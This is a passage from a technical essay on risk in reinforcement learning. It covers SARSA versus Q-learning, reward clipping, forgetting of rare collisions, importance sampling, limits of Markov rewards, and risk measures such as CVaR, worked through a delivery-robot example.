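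Deep Q-learning usually uses a version that takes less compute. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network in training selects the action and a second network, called the target network, evaluates it. The target network is a periodic copy of the first, so the two share most of their history and their errors are far from independent. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses the same pair of networks with an update altered for risk. It describes another source of bias in that setting, which acts in the opposite direction and makes the estimates too pessimistic.

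### Cliff walking and SARSA

Another distortion comes from the learner's exploration. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate it in their textbook with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 point, but stepping onto a cliff square subtracts 100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent moves at random on 10% of its steps.

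Q-learning learns the shortest path, 13 steps along the edge. But during training the agent accidentally steps off the edge on 1 move in 40, so it falls on more than a fifth of its crossings. These falls don't lower the value of the squares at the edge, because the target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

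Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA updates its values using the next action the agent actually takes. At the edge, that action is sometimes a step off the cliff, so the edge squares lose value. SARSA therefore learns a longer path away from the cliff and earns more reward during training than Q-learning.

The better method depends on where the slips come from. If they come only from exploration, and exploration stops after training, the edge path is safe in this grid and SARSA's detour wastes steps. SARSA also moves to the edge path if its exploration rate falls gradually to zero. Slips from wet wheels continue after training, but they are part of the transition probabilities, so Q-learning takes them into account too. SARSA is therefore cautious about its own random moves but otherwise as risk-neutral as Q-learning. That caution is useful for a robot that keeps exploring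 while it works among people.

### Clipped and rescaled rewards

In 2013, researchers at DeepMind replaced the Q-table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), to learn Atari video games from screen images. Scores vary widely between games, so they clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 to use the same settings for all games.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 removes the difference between severe and mild penalties. For the delivery robot, a collision and a minute of driving both become −1, and a delivery becomes +1. The short route is then worth −8.0, the long route −28 and parking 0, so the robot never leaves the depot. If it couldn't park, it would take the short route through the yard for every value of C.

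The 2015 version of DQN also limited the error, the difference between the target and the estimate, to between −1 and 1. Many later programs keep this feature under the name Huber loss. Even if the rewards aren't clipped, a collision then lowers the estimate no more than an ordinary error of 1 point would. With one collision for every 999 safe crossings, the estimate settles at 89.999, almost exactly the return of a safe trip. Designers can avoid this problem by dividing all the rewards by about 30,000 before training, so that even a collision produces an error of about 1.

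Later methods rescale the targets instead of clipping the rewards. Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2016, tracks the average and spread of the targets and trains the network on normalised values. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the last layer to keep the predictions in the original units the same. Rescaling preserves the true ranking, but the network has to be very accurate, because on a scale set by collisions, the 10.1-point difference between the robot's two routes is about 1% of a standard deviation.

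Tobias Pohlen and colleagues proposed a different method in 2018, in which the network learns a squashed version of each value x:

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

Squashing turns 90 into 9.4 and −30,010 into −472. A collision's return is about 333 times as large as a safe return before squashing, but only about 50 times as large afterwards. If each action has one certain result, squashing doesn't change how the actions rank. If results are random, the network averages the squashed values and understates rare losses. The robot would rate the short route at about 82, and C would have to be about 99,000, instead of 19,900, before the robot went round the yard.

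| Treatment | Value of short route | Value of long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 70 | Long route |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | −8.0 | −28 | Stay parked (0) |
| Errors clipped to ±1 | 90.0 | 70 | Short route |
| Pop-Art, in original units | 59.9 | 70 | Long route |
| Squashing, in original units | 82 | 70 | Short route |

Each method would reach these values with unlimited data, so results from limited data will also include sampling error. Anyone who calculates C carefully should also check what the training program does to it.

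### Forgetting rare events

DQN stores its recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Even if the robot takes only the short route, a random batch of 32 trips contains a collision about 3% of the time. Once the robot has learned to avoid the yard, new trips gradually push the old collisions out of the buffer.

A table would keep its low estimate for the yard, but a network may not. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a simple game to show this. A player on a hill earns more the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far. A good policy is to climb when she is below a certain height and step back when she is above it. A DQN quickly learned such a policy, but with more training it began moving uphill everywhere and fell. On the standard task of balancing a pole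 on a cart, its failures settled at a constant rate. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident.

*Trial without Error* (2017) found the same pattern in an agent that learns its policy more directly. After the agent mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between 1 in a billion and 3 in 10. The rate of these attempts fell only when the researchers stopped the agent's learning.

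Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a separate network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of each training batch for this network comes from safe states and half from a permanent store of danger states, which are states that came shortly before a catastrophe. The program subtracts this probability, multiplied by a constant λ, from the Q-learning target.

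With a warning distance of five steps, the agent on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs. Balancing the pole needed a warning distance of 20 steps, because five steps before a failure it was too late to recover. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agent lost fewer lives and scored more. In Seaquest, another Atari game, it scored more but lost lives about as often.

They also prove that, if the fear model is accurate, the fear penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λ times the probability that the best policy visits danger states. This is reassuring if good policies avoid danger entirely, but less so for the delivery robot. Half of each batch consists of danger states, so the fear model can learn where accidents happen but not how often. Its score for the last stretch of the yard would be about the same whether 1 crossing in 1,000 or 1 in a million ended in a collision.

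Recent work suggests that Q-value estimates are still less accurate in rare states. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to test deep Q-learning on rare failures. Most use actor-critic methods, in which one network estimates Q-values and another chooses actions. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, compared estimated Q-values with the returns that followed. For two standard methods, the errors grew considerably as states became rarer. Their average errors were 4,343 and 5,945, compared with 1,647 for a method that combines several Q-networks. Each estimate was compared with a single realised return instead of the true expected value, so part of the error is due to chance. However, chance can't explain the gap between the methods if they faced similar conditions.

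### Sampling rare events more often

#### Replaying collisions

The simplest remedy is to replay accidents more often than they happened. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) stores collisions and safe trips in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. This is meant to solve the opposite of the robot's problem, because random driving early in training produces so many collisions that the risk predictor can make the car too cautious.

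Prioritised replay does this automatically by sampling stored transitions more often the larger their errors. Suppose the robot's buffer holds 10,000 crossings, ten of them collisions, and the robot's estimate is the correct value, 59.9. A safe crossing then has an error of about 30, and a collision has an error of about 30,000. If the sampling probability is proportional to the error, half of the samples are collisions.

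Without a correction, this would make the robot far too pessimistic, and its estimate would settle at about −833. The usual correction multiplies each update by

wᵢ = (1 / (N Pᵢ))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions and Pᵢ is the probability of choosing transition i. With β = 1, collisions have a weight of 0.002 and safe crossings a weight of about 2, which brings the average back to 59.9.

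*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses prioritised replay with an actor-critic method for driving. In its data, the measured risk was close to zero most of the time, and uniform sampling under-represented the occasional spikes. The method combines the errors in predicted reward and predicted risk into one priority, gives more weight to whichever error is larger, and raises β gradually to 1 during training.

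The learner can't replay an accident that has never happened, and ten collisions are a small sample even if the program replays them thousands of times. Replay may not prevent forgetting either. When Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often, they saw no improvement over an ordinary DQN.

#### Importance sampling in a simulator

A simulator can produce new accidents. Importance sampling draws events from a distribution q instead of the true distribution p and multiplies each result by p/q, which leaves the average unchanged.

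Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, built this into Q-learning for mobile computing. A car or phone sends its computing jobs to a nearby server, and its data has to follow as the user moves. Servers rarely fail, but a failure interrupts the service unless there is a backup on another server. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. The simulator triggers a failure with a raised probability q instead of the true probability p.
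2. The program sets the weight w to p/q if a failure occurred and to (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.
3. It updates the estimate with a weighted target: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)].
4. It updates two running figures for the state, T for the contribution of failures to its value and U for the contribution of everything else. It then sets q to |T| / (|T| + |U|), within fixed limits that keep the weights from becoming extreme.

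The weights cancel the change in probability, so the average target is the same as in the real system. Siew and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges to the true optimal Q-values under the usual step-size conditions.

For the delivery robot with C at 30,000, collisions contribute about −30 to the short route's value and safe trips about 90, so the rule in step 4 sets q at 25%. A collision then has a weight of 0.004 and a safe trip 1.33. The standard deviation of the weighted returns is about 104 instead of 951, so separating the two routes by two standard errors takes about 420 simulated crossings instead of 35,000.

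In their simulations the true failure rate was 1%. With nine possible locations and a failure cost of 15,000, the algorithm learned these values for one state:

| Placement of the backup | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|
| On a different server | −15.1 |
| No backup | −75.2 |
| On the same server as the main service | −81.2 |

The ranking is sensible, since a backup on the same server uses storage but fails along with the main service. However, a 1% chance of losing 15,000 should lower the second and third values by about 150 points, and they are only 60 to 66 points below the first. The estimates for these two bad options had probably not converged.

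Siew and colleagues also tested the finished policies with failures at their natural rate. The policies from importance sampling had a lower cost than those from ordinary Q-learning, both on average and when servers failed. In the larger test, which used deep Q-learning, the importance-sampling policies had a higher cost in normal operation because of the backups. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the ordinary learners in the smaller test ended up with uniform or random policies that moved data needlessly. A better-trained ordinary learner might have narrowed the gap.

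#### What the weights require

The method needs the true failure probability to calculate the weights. If the robot's designers believe the collision rate is 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000, the learner will converge quickly and precisely on 87 points for the short route, and the robot will cross the yard. Importance sampling is more useful when designers know the rate of a trigger, such as someone stepping out, but have to learn how the robot's actions affect the result.

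The simulator must also be able to produce every kind of failure that matters. Corso and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased only if q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. A simulator that makes pedestrians step out more often but leaves out reversing forklifts gives no information about the risk from those forklifts.

Full coverage isn't enough if q makes some serious failures much rarer than they really are, because a few samples will then have enormous weights. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) warns that the variance can be infinite without safeguards, and restricts q to distributions that keep the variance finite. When the method weights whole trips, the problem grows with the length of the trip because the weights for each step multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of 1,024. One-step Q-learning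 needs only one weight per update.

Designers need these weights when they change how likely each outcome is, but not when they only change which actions a one-step Q-learner tries. The learner's target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action it actually takes. Kumar and Webster (2021), in *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning*, try actions near the current best estimate more often. In a problem of planning new power stations, their method found better solutions than ordinary random exploration, and the solutions varied less between runs. A robot that tries the yard more often in this way makes more crossings, but each one still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision.

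#### Testing the finished policy

The same technique can measure how often a finished policy fails. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross a small grid with moving lava until its policy stopped changing. A second program then controlled the lava and learned which movements cause failures, and the results were weighted to reflect the lava's natural behaviour. The agent failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes.

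Plain sampling needed 19,306 episodes on average before its estimate of this rate stabilized, while the weighted method needed 552. The weighted method's episodes were about four times as long, so the reduction in simulated steps was proportionally smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884.

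## What a single reward signal cannot express about risk

A program that estimates every Q-value perfectly still optimises only what its reward expresses. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. If it is true, designers can express any sensible attitude to risk by choosing the right rewards.

Bowling and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis is true. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth axiom about time, called temporal γ-indifference.

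The four utility axioms alone already lead to a reward, but not to a Markov one. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and designers can define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them can require a complete record of the run, and the same collision may receive a different penalty each time. The fifth axiom lets the designers calculate the rewards without that record.

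### Temporal γ-indifference

The axiom is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two histories will happen, and one of them must begin with an extra step. Under the axiom, the person doesn't care which history gets the extra step.

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two histories the robot gets: a quiet trip or a trip with a near miss toward the end. The extra step is another near miss, added early in one of these trips. If it is added to the quiet trip, the robot has exactly one near miss however the coin lands. If it is added to the other trip, the robot has either two near misses or none. Under the axiom, these gambles are equally good. With a penalty of 50 points per near miss, both lose 50 points on average.

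Suppose the designers think a second near miss on the same trip is worse than the first, because it suggests a fault, and they assign it a penalty of 150 points. The gamble between two near misses and none now loses 100 points on average, while the certain single near miss still loses 50. Their preferences violate the axiom, and no fixed penalty per near miss can represent them.

With discounting, a step can also shrink everything that comes after it. If history A is better than history B by some amount, then t followed by A is better than t followed by B by γ(t) times that amount. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. When all five axioms hold, the utility has the form

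u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the structure that the Bellman equation uses.

### Acceptable policies that no Markov reward can pick out

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that designers who list the policies they find acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward that makes those policies optimal and all others worse, even when the list is simple. In one example, the acceptable policies are those that make a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

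In an example with two corridors, a robot can keep left or right in each, and people can adapt to either side as long as it is consistent. The acceptable policies are therefore left-left and right-right. A Markov reward gives a fixed number of points for keeping left in the first corridor, whatever the robot does in the second. The two mixed policies then have the same total return as the two consistent ones, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixed ones. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this kind to the fifth axiom. Designers can avoid the problem by choosing one side.

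Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They ran it on random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some lists had no suitable reward, and these lists were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

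### A limit on expected harm

Designers may ask for the highest return subject to a separate limit on expected harm, instead of setting a penalty. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Using an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice, Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate both independence and continuity.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
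| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. Any gamble that meets the limit ranks above any gamble that doesn't. Independence then fails as follows:

1. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR. Its expected rewards are 0.5 and 0, so it meets the limit.
2. Let B be LL for certain. Its rewards are 1 and −1, so it breaks the limit and ranks below A.
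3. Replace each gamble with an even chance of that gamble or RR. The expected rewards become 0.25 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5 and 0 for B. Both now meet the limit, and B ranks higher because its main reward is higher.

For continuity, keep A and compare it with an even chance of LR or RR, which has expected rewards of 0 and 0. This gamble ranks below A and above LL, so some mixture of A and LL should be exactly as good. But a mixture with any chance of LL breaks the limit and ranks too low, while A on its own ranks too high. (The published version uses RR in place of LL here, which can't be right, because RR meets the limit.)

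The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose the designers allow at most one collision in 2,000 trips on average. The best policy within that limit crosses the yard on a randomly chosen half of trips and earns 79.95 points a trip before any collision penalty. No value of the penalty C makes this policy the only optimal one. If C is below 19,900, the robot always crosses and breaks the limit, and if C is above 19,900, it never crosses and earns 70. At exactly 19,900 the policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two routes, including crossing every time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) makes the general point. With the right exchange rate between reward and harm, the solution to a constrained problem is also optimal in an unconstrained one, but usually so are other policies that violate the limit.

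Szepesvári also shows that the best policy under a limit can depend on where runs start, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state. In his two-state example, one action in the left state earns a point but counts against the limit. An agent that starts on the left 75% of the time has to decline the point two times in three, but if it starts there 60% of the time, it has to decline only one time in three. If half of the delivery company's trips left from a second depot with no yard nearby, the robot could cross the yard on every trip from the first depot and still meet the limit.

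Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several expected rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does so. For a robot with a delivery score and a collision count, the only option is therefore a fixed penalty per collision. A Markov reward can express a limit on one of the rewards only in degenerate cases, where every policy meets the limit, no policy can exceed it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically. In nearly all cases, it also cannot express strict priority for one reward or the goal of maximising the worst of several rewards. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise find that no reward fixed over time can express a wider family of goals that includes constrained problems.

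Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. A weaker standard requires only that one particular policy be the sole optimal one. Some Markov reward always achieves this if the policy doesn't randomise or depend on the history. They defend the stronger standard by arguing that training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. The half-and-half policy fails even the weaker standard, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes both routes optimal.

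### Aversion to harm and aversion to spread

A large C expresses aversion to harm and is compatible with all five axioms. People can also be averse to spread, meaning they care how a given amount of expected harm is distributed over runs.

Suppose one program controls 20 robots that each make one trip a day, and the reward signal subtracts a penalty C for each collision. If faults are independent and each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision per trip, about one day in 50 has at least one collision. If the robots share a fault in the map, all 20 collide on one day in 1,000 and none collide on the other days. Both cases average 0.02 collisions a day, so the expected daily penalty is 0.02C in both, whatever the value of C. Yet many people would consider 20 collisions in a day much worse than 20 spread over several years.

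A penalty that grows with the square of the number of collisions in a day distinguishes independent faults from the shared fault. The expected penalty is about 0.0204C with independent faults and 0.4C with the shared fault, almost 20 times as much. This penalty is an ordinary utility over whole days and satisfies the four utility axioms, but it violates temporal γ-indifference because a collision matters more when others have already happened that day.

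Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Designers therefore can't make an agent risk-averse by replacing a reward with a second Markov reward whose return is a logarithmic, quadratic or exponential utility of the first one's return. Under a logarithmic utility, for example, 10 points matter more to an agent that has earned 10 than to one that has earned 1,000, but a Markov reward has to give the same number in both cases.

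The theorem covers every trajectory one could write down, including impossible ones. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history. The delivery robot's single trip is one such environment. The whole trip can be inferred from its ending, so the designers can give that ending any utility. This is why a larger C alone can make the robot choose as a risk-averse person would. The exception does not apply when the robot makes several trips in a run and returns to the same depot state after different mornings. A reward written for one tree may also fail in another environment.

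#### When the best policy depends on the past

A small game from Bowling and colleagues shows how aversion to variance can change the form of the best policy. A coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1 point, and the agent then chooses between 0 and 1 more. The goal is to maximize the average total minus a weight times the variance of the total.

Consider an agent that gets 0 or 1 point from a fair coin toss and can then take an extra point. Its objective is the average total minus a weight times the variance. Always taking the extra point gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking it only after a 0 always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and is better when the weight is above 2. This second policy requires the agent to remember the toss. If the state doesn't record the toss, a Markov reward gives the extra point the same value after either result, so it can't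 make this the only optimal policy.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty weight of 3, a coin toss between 0 and 1 point scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the agent prefers a certain 0 to the toss, even though it prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0.

#### Keeping a way back

Some instructions about risk concern what could happen as well as what does happen. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Designers can write a suitable reward for any one environment by working out which states the agent can return from, but no ordinary reward works in every environment, except in trivial cases. Such instructions are useful when the real environment is more dangerous than the simulator, because a robot that avoids risky states has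 more margin for error than one that avoids only the states where harm occurs.

### When preferences need two numbers

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives the lexicographic rule from a "Safety First" axiom, under which any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble without one. This violates continuity, one of the four utility axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared in order. His theorem doesn't specify the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that two numbers are enough if preferences satisfy Safety First and are continuous among safe outcomes.

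Each option's score has two numbers. The first is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the expected utility from the safe outcomes, and it matters only when the first numbers are equal. The delivery robot's short route across the yard scores (−0.001, 89.91), the long route (0, 70) and parking (0, 0). The robot therefore takes the long route, and it ranks parking above the short route.

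Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, while constrained ones also violate independence. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that a lexicographic problem has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, while a constrained problem may not. Their proof assumes that both numbers in the reward are discounted, but the safety probability in their own two-number reward isn't. For runs with a fixed end, such as the robot's trip, working backwards from the end gives the same conclusion without discounting.

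They acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, and that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. On the robot's site, for example, any C above 19,900 leads to the long route. But if that route became 100 minutes longer, its return would fall to −30. A robot with C at 25,000 would then cross the yard again, while the lexicographic robot would park.

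### Whether the preferences are mistaken

One defence of the reward hypothesis is that people whose preferences violate the axioms should change their preferences. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to the psychological evidence that people choose inconsistently. They separate the expression of a goal from the behaviour of those pursuing it, and their theorem applies to goals that people can express rationally. In their workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate instead treat constrained and risk-averse tasks as legitimate and regard the hypothesis as disproved. The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which preferences count as goals.

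The case for revision is strongest for independence. Under the limit of one collision in 2,000 trips, a robot that has to commit to one route goes round the yard, because the short route breaks the limit. If there is an even chance that the robot breaks down before leaving, the short route's overall risk falls to 1 in 2,000. That meets the limit, so the robot plans to cross the yard. If it then starts normally, it crosses at the full risk of 1 in 1,000. The designers would have rejected that risk had they considered the trip at that moment, and a breakdown that didn't happen is a poor reason to expose people to it.

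A defender of limits can answer that a limit is often a requirement imposed on the designers rather than a preference. A regulator may cap a fleet's average collision rate because the public can check an average more easily than a price per injury. The designers must then obey the cap whether or not it follows from a utility function. This is a good reason to solve constrained problems, but it doesn't show that the cap is a good measure of how bad a collision is.

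The other axioms are harder to defend as requirements of rationality. Someone who gives safety absolute priority may be impractical, but is not inconsistent. A person can also rationally mind the second near miss more than the first. Temporal γ-indifference mainly describes preferences that are convenient for an algorithm that keeps no record of the past.

Recent work puts less weight on the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions the field should relax. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats what rewards can express as only one question about them, and notes that much of their history has more to do with what they make easy to compute.

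### Adding the past to the state

The other defence is that a single reward is enough if the state includes more information. If the controller's state includes the number of collisions so far that day, the designers can subtract C for the first, 3C for the second, 5C for the third, and so on. The change-in-utility formula gives these penalties, which add up to C times the square of the day's collisions. A Markov reward on the larger state therefore expresses the aversion to bad days exactly. Similarly, if the state includes the return so far, a Markov reward can express any utility of the total return.

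The larger state makes learning harder. A count from 0 to 20 multiplies the number of states by 21, and a running total of points multiplies it by far more. Abel and colleagues avoided history-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. The policy has to see the record, not just the reward that designers compute from it, because the best policy may depend on the record.

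*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from the full history and then looks for a smaller state that is sufficient. One of its axioms is that the decision-maker always agrees with his future self. In the breakdown example, the robot's designers did not agree with their future selves.

Adding information to the state can't make a reward express a preference that violates independence. Even a reward that uses the complete history ranks policies by the expected value of some utility, and such rankings always satisfy independence. In the coin game, designers could record the toss and reward a total of exactly 1, which would produce the right policy for that game. But if the toss gave 0 or 0.1 instead of 0 or 1, a variance weight of 3 would favour always taking the extra point, and the designers would need a new reward. Recording the collisions so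 far doesn't turn a limit on the average rate into a reward either, because the limit depends on all runs, including those that have not happened.

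## Objectives that give bad outcomes more weight

Designers can have the program maximise a risk measure instead of raising the penalty C. A risk measure turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. Many risk measures, like the variance penalty in the coin game, represent preferences that no fixed reward for each step can represent.

### Definitions

Let X be the total return of a run. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, define several of these measures. The main ones are:

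- The worst-case objective is the lowest return that has any chance of occurring.
- Mean minus variance is E[X] − λVar[X]. A larger λ makes spread count for more.
- Value at risk, VaR_α, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of runs. It is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least α.
- CVaR_α is the average return over that worst fraction, (1/α) ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 0 to α.
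- The entropic risk measure is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], with β above 0.

CVaR equals the expected return when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α falls to 0. The entropic measure also moves from the expected return toward the worst case as β rises from 0. With β = 0.01, a return of −910 has about 22,000 times the weight of a return of 90, because each 100-point drop in return multiplies the weight by about 2.72.

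### The robot's thresholds

The delivery robot's short route returns 90 on 999 trips in 1,000 and −10 − C on the other. The long route always returns 70. If α is at least 0.001, the short route's CVaR is

90 − (0.001/α)(100 + C)

This is the formula for the expected return with the collision probability multiplied by 1/α. Setting it equal to 70 gives the penalty at which the two routes tie. The same calculation for the other measures gives these thresholds:

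| Objective | Penalty C above which the long route wins |
|---|---|
| Expected return | 19,900 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.005 | About 1,800 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 900 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | About 440 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 |
| Worst case | Any penalty, even 0 |
| VaR at 1% | None; the short route always wins |

VaR at 1% does not capture collisions, because they happen on only 0.1% of trips. The return at the edge of the worst 1% is 90 whatever the value of C.

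The worst-case objective has the opposite problem. Suppose the long route has a 1 in a billion chance of a severe collision on each trip. The route's worst return is then below 0, so the robot stays parked. At 20 trips a day, the company would give up every delivery to prevent a collision that would happen, on average, about once in 137,000 years.

Mean minus variance with λ = 0.005 approximates the entropic measure with β = 0.01 when returns vary little, but the two differ on rare, large losses. When C is 440, the short route scores 70 on the entropic measure and about 88 on mean minus variance.

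The entropic measure also depends on the units of reward. If programmers divide all the rewards by 100 to make training easier and leave β at 0.01, the threshold rises from 440 to about 10,900 points on the original scale. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because dividing every return by 100 also divides the CVaR by 100.

### How the penalty and the risk measure overlap

Whether a collision penalty of 100 is too low depends on the objective. A robot that maximises expected return would accept a 10% collision risk rather than take the long route. A robot that maximises CVaR, the average return over the worst 1% of outcomes, would accept only a 0.1% risk, the same as a risk-neutral robot with a penalty of 19,900.

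Combining a collision penalty with a risk measure can make a robot far more cautious than its designers intended. Suppose they would accept a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 rather than leave the robot parked, so they set the penalty C at about 9 million. If a colleague then switches the objective to the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, the robot accepts a risk of only 1 in 10 million. A reviewer needs to know both the penalty and the risk measure to work out how much risk the robot will accept.

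A collision penalty and a risk measure are not interchangeable, because the penalty affects only collisions, while the risk measure gives more weight to low returns of every kind. Suppose a gate on the long route closes on 1 trip in 100 and makes the robot wait an hour. The long route then returns 10 on its worst 1% of trips, which is below the short route's CVaR of 30 with C at 500. The robot, which would have taken the long route without the gate, now crosses the yard and puts people at risk to avoid a harmless wait.

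A risk measure also can't account for a harm that the reward leaves out. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, trained a simulated robot to move through a crowd with no explicit penalty for collisions. The robot earned 0.1 points per unit of distance towards a goal 10 units away and lost 0.02 per time step. A collision ended the run, so the robot missed the reward for the remaining distance. They compared the expected return, CVaR and an objective from cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that gives extra weight to rare gains and losses. Training on the prospect-theory objective led to fewer bad outcomes than training on the expected return, but slightly lower returns on the best runs.

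A run that ends in a collision half a unit from the goal loses at most 0.05 points of progress. Its return is almost the same as that of a successful run, so no risk measure based on returns can give it much extra weight.

### When a robot reconsiders its plan

A static risk measure is evaluated at the start of a run, over the return of the whole run. This causes a problem if the robot reapplies the measure partway through.

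Suppose the robot maximises CVaR over the worst 1%, with C at 9,900. On 1 trip in 100, it finds after 10 minutes that the long route is blocked. It can turn back, for a total of −20, or cut through the yard and deliver at the usual time for 70 points. Cutting through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, which would bring the total to −9,930.

| Plan if the route is blocked | CVaR judged at the depot | CVaR judged at the blockage |
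|---|---|---|
| Cut through the yard | 60 | −930 |
| Turn back | −20 | −20 |

At the depot, the better plan is to cut through the yard if the robot meets a blockage, because a collision requires both a blockage and bad luck in the yard and so happens on 1 trip in 100,000. Once the robot is at a blockage, the chance of a collision from cutting through is 1 in 1,000, so it abandons the plan and turns back. Measured from the depot, this behavior has a CVaR of −20, which is worse by the robot's own objective than the 0 it would get by staying parked.

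*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over time. "Fixed" CVaR applies the same α at each decision and can lead an agent to abandon its plan, as in this example. "Precommitted" CVaR keeps to the plan that was best at the start, which amounts to changing α along the way. With precommitted CVaR, the robot would judge the choice at the blockage by the plain average, 60 against −20, and cut through.

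"Nested" CVaR works backwards and applies the measure at each step to the values from the next step:

ρ₀(r₀ + ρ₁(r₁ + ρ₂(r₂ + …)))

Each ρ is a risk measure applied to what could happen next. At the blockage, the better option is worth −20. At the depot, the worst 1% of trips are those that reach the blockage, so the long route is also worth −20 and the robot stays parked.

Gagne and Dayan found the same three patterns in a small grid above a pit of lava. Reaching the goal earned 3 points, taking the exit lost 2 and falling into the lava lost 15. At a risk level of 18%, the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square. The fixed agent set out for the goal but turned back if an accidental move took it closer to the lava. The nested agent headed for the exit from the start.

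#### Time consistency

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency for risk measures. If two plans have the same cost now, and one is at least as good from the next step on whatever happens, a time-consistent measure must rank that plan at least as high today. Under standard conditions, every such measure has the nested form.

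In the coin game, a variance-averse agent gave up an extra point after a lucky toss. A limit on variance can have the same effect. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. To keep the variance of the total cost below 25, the planner rejects a second stage that always costs 10 and chooses one that costs 20 if the first stage cost 0 and 10 otherwise, so the total is always 20.

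#### What nested measures lose

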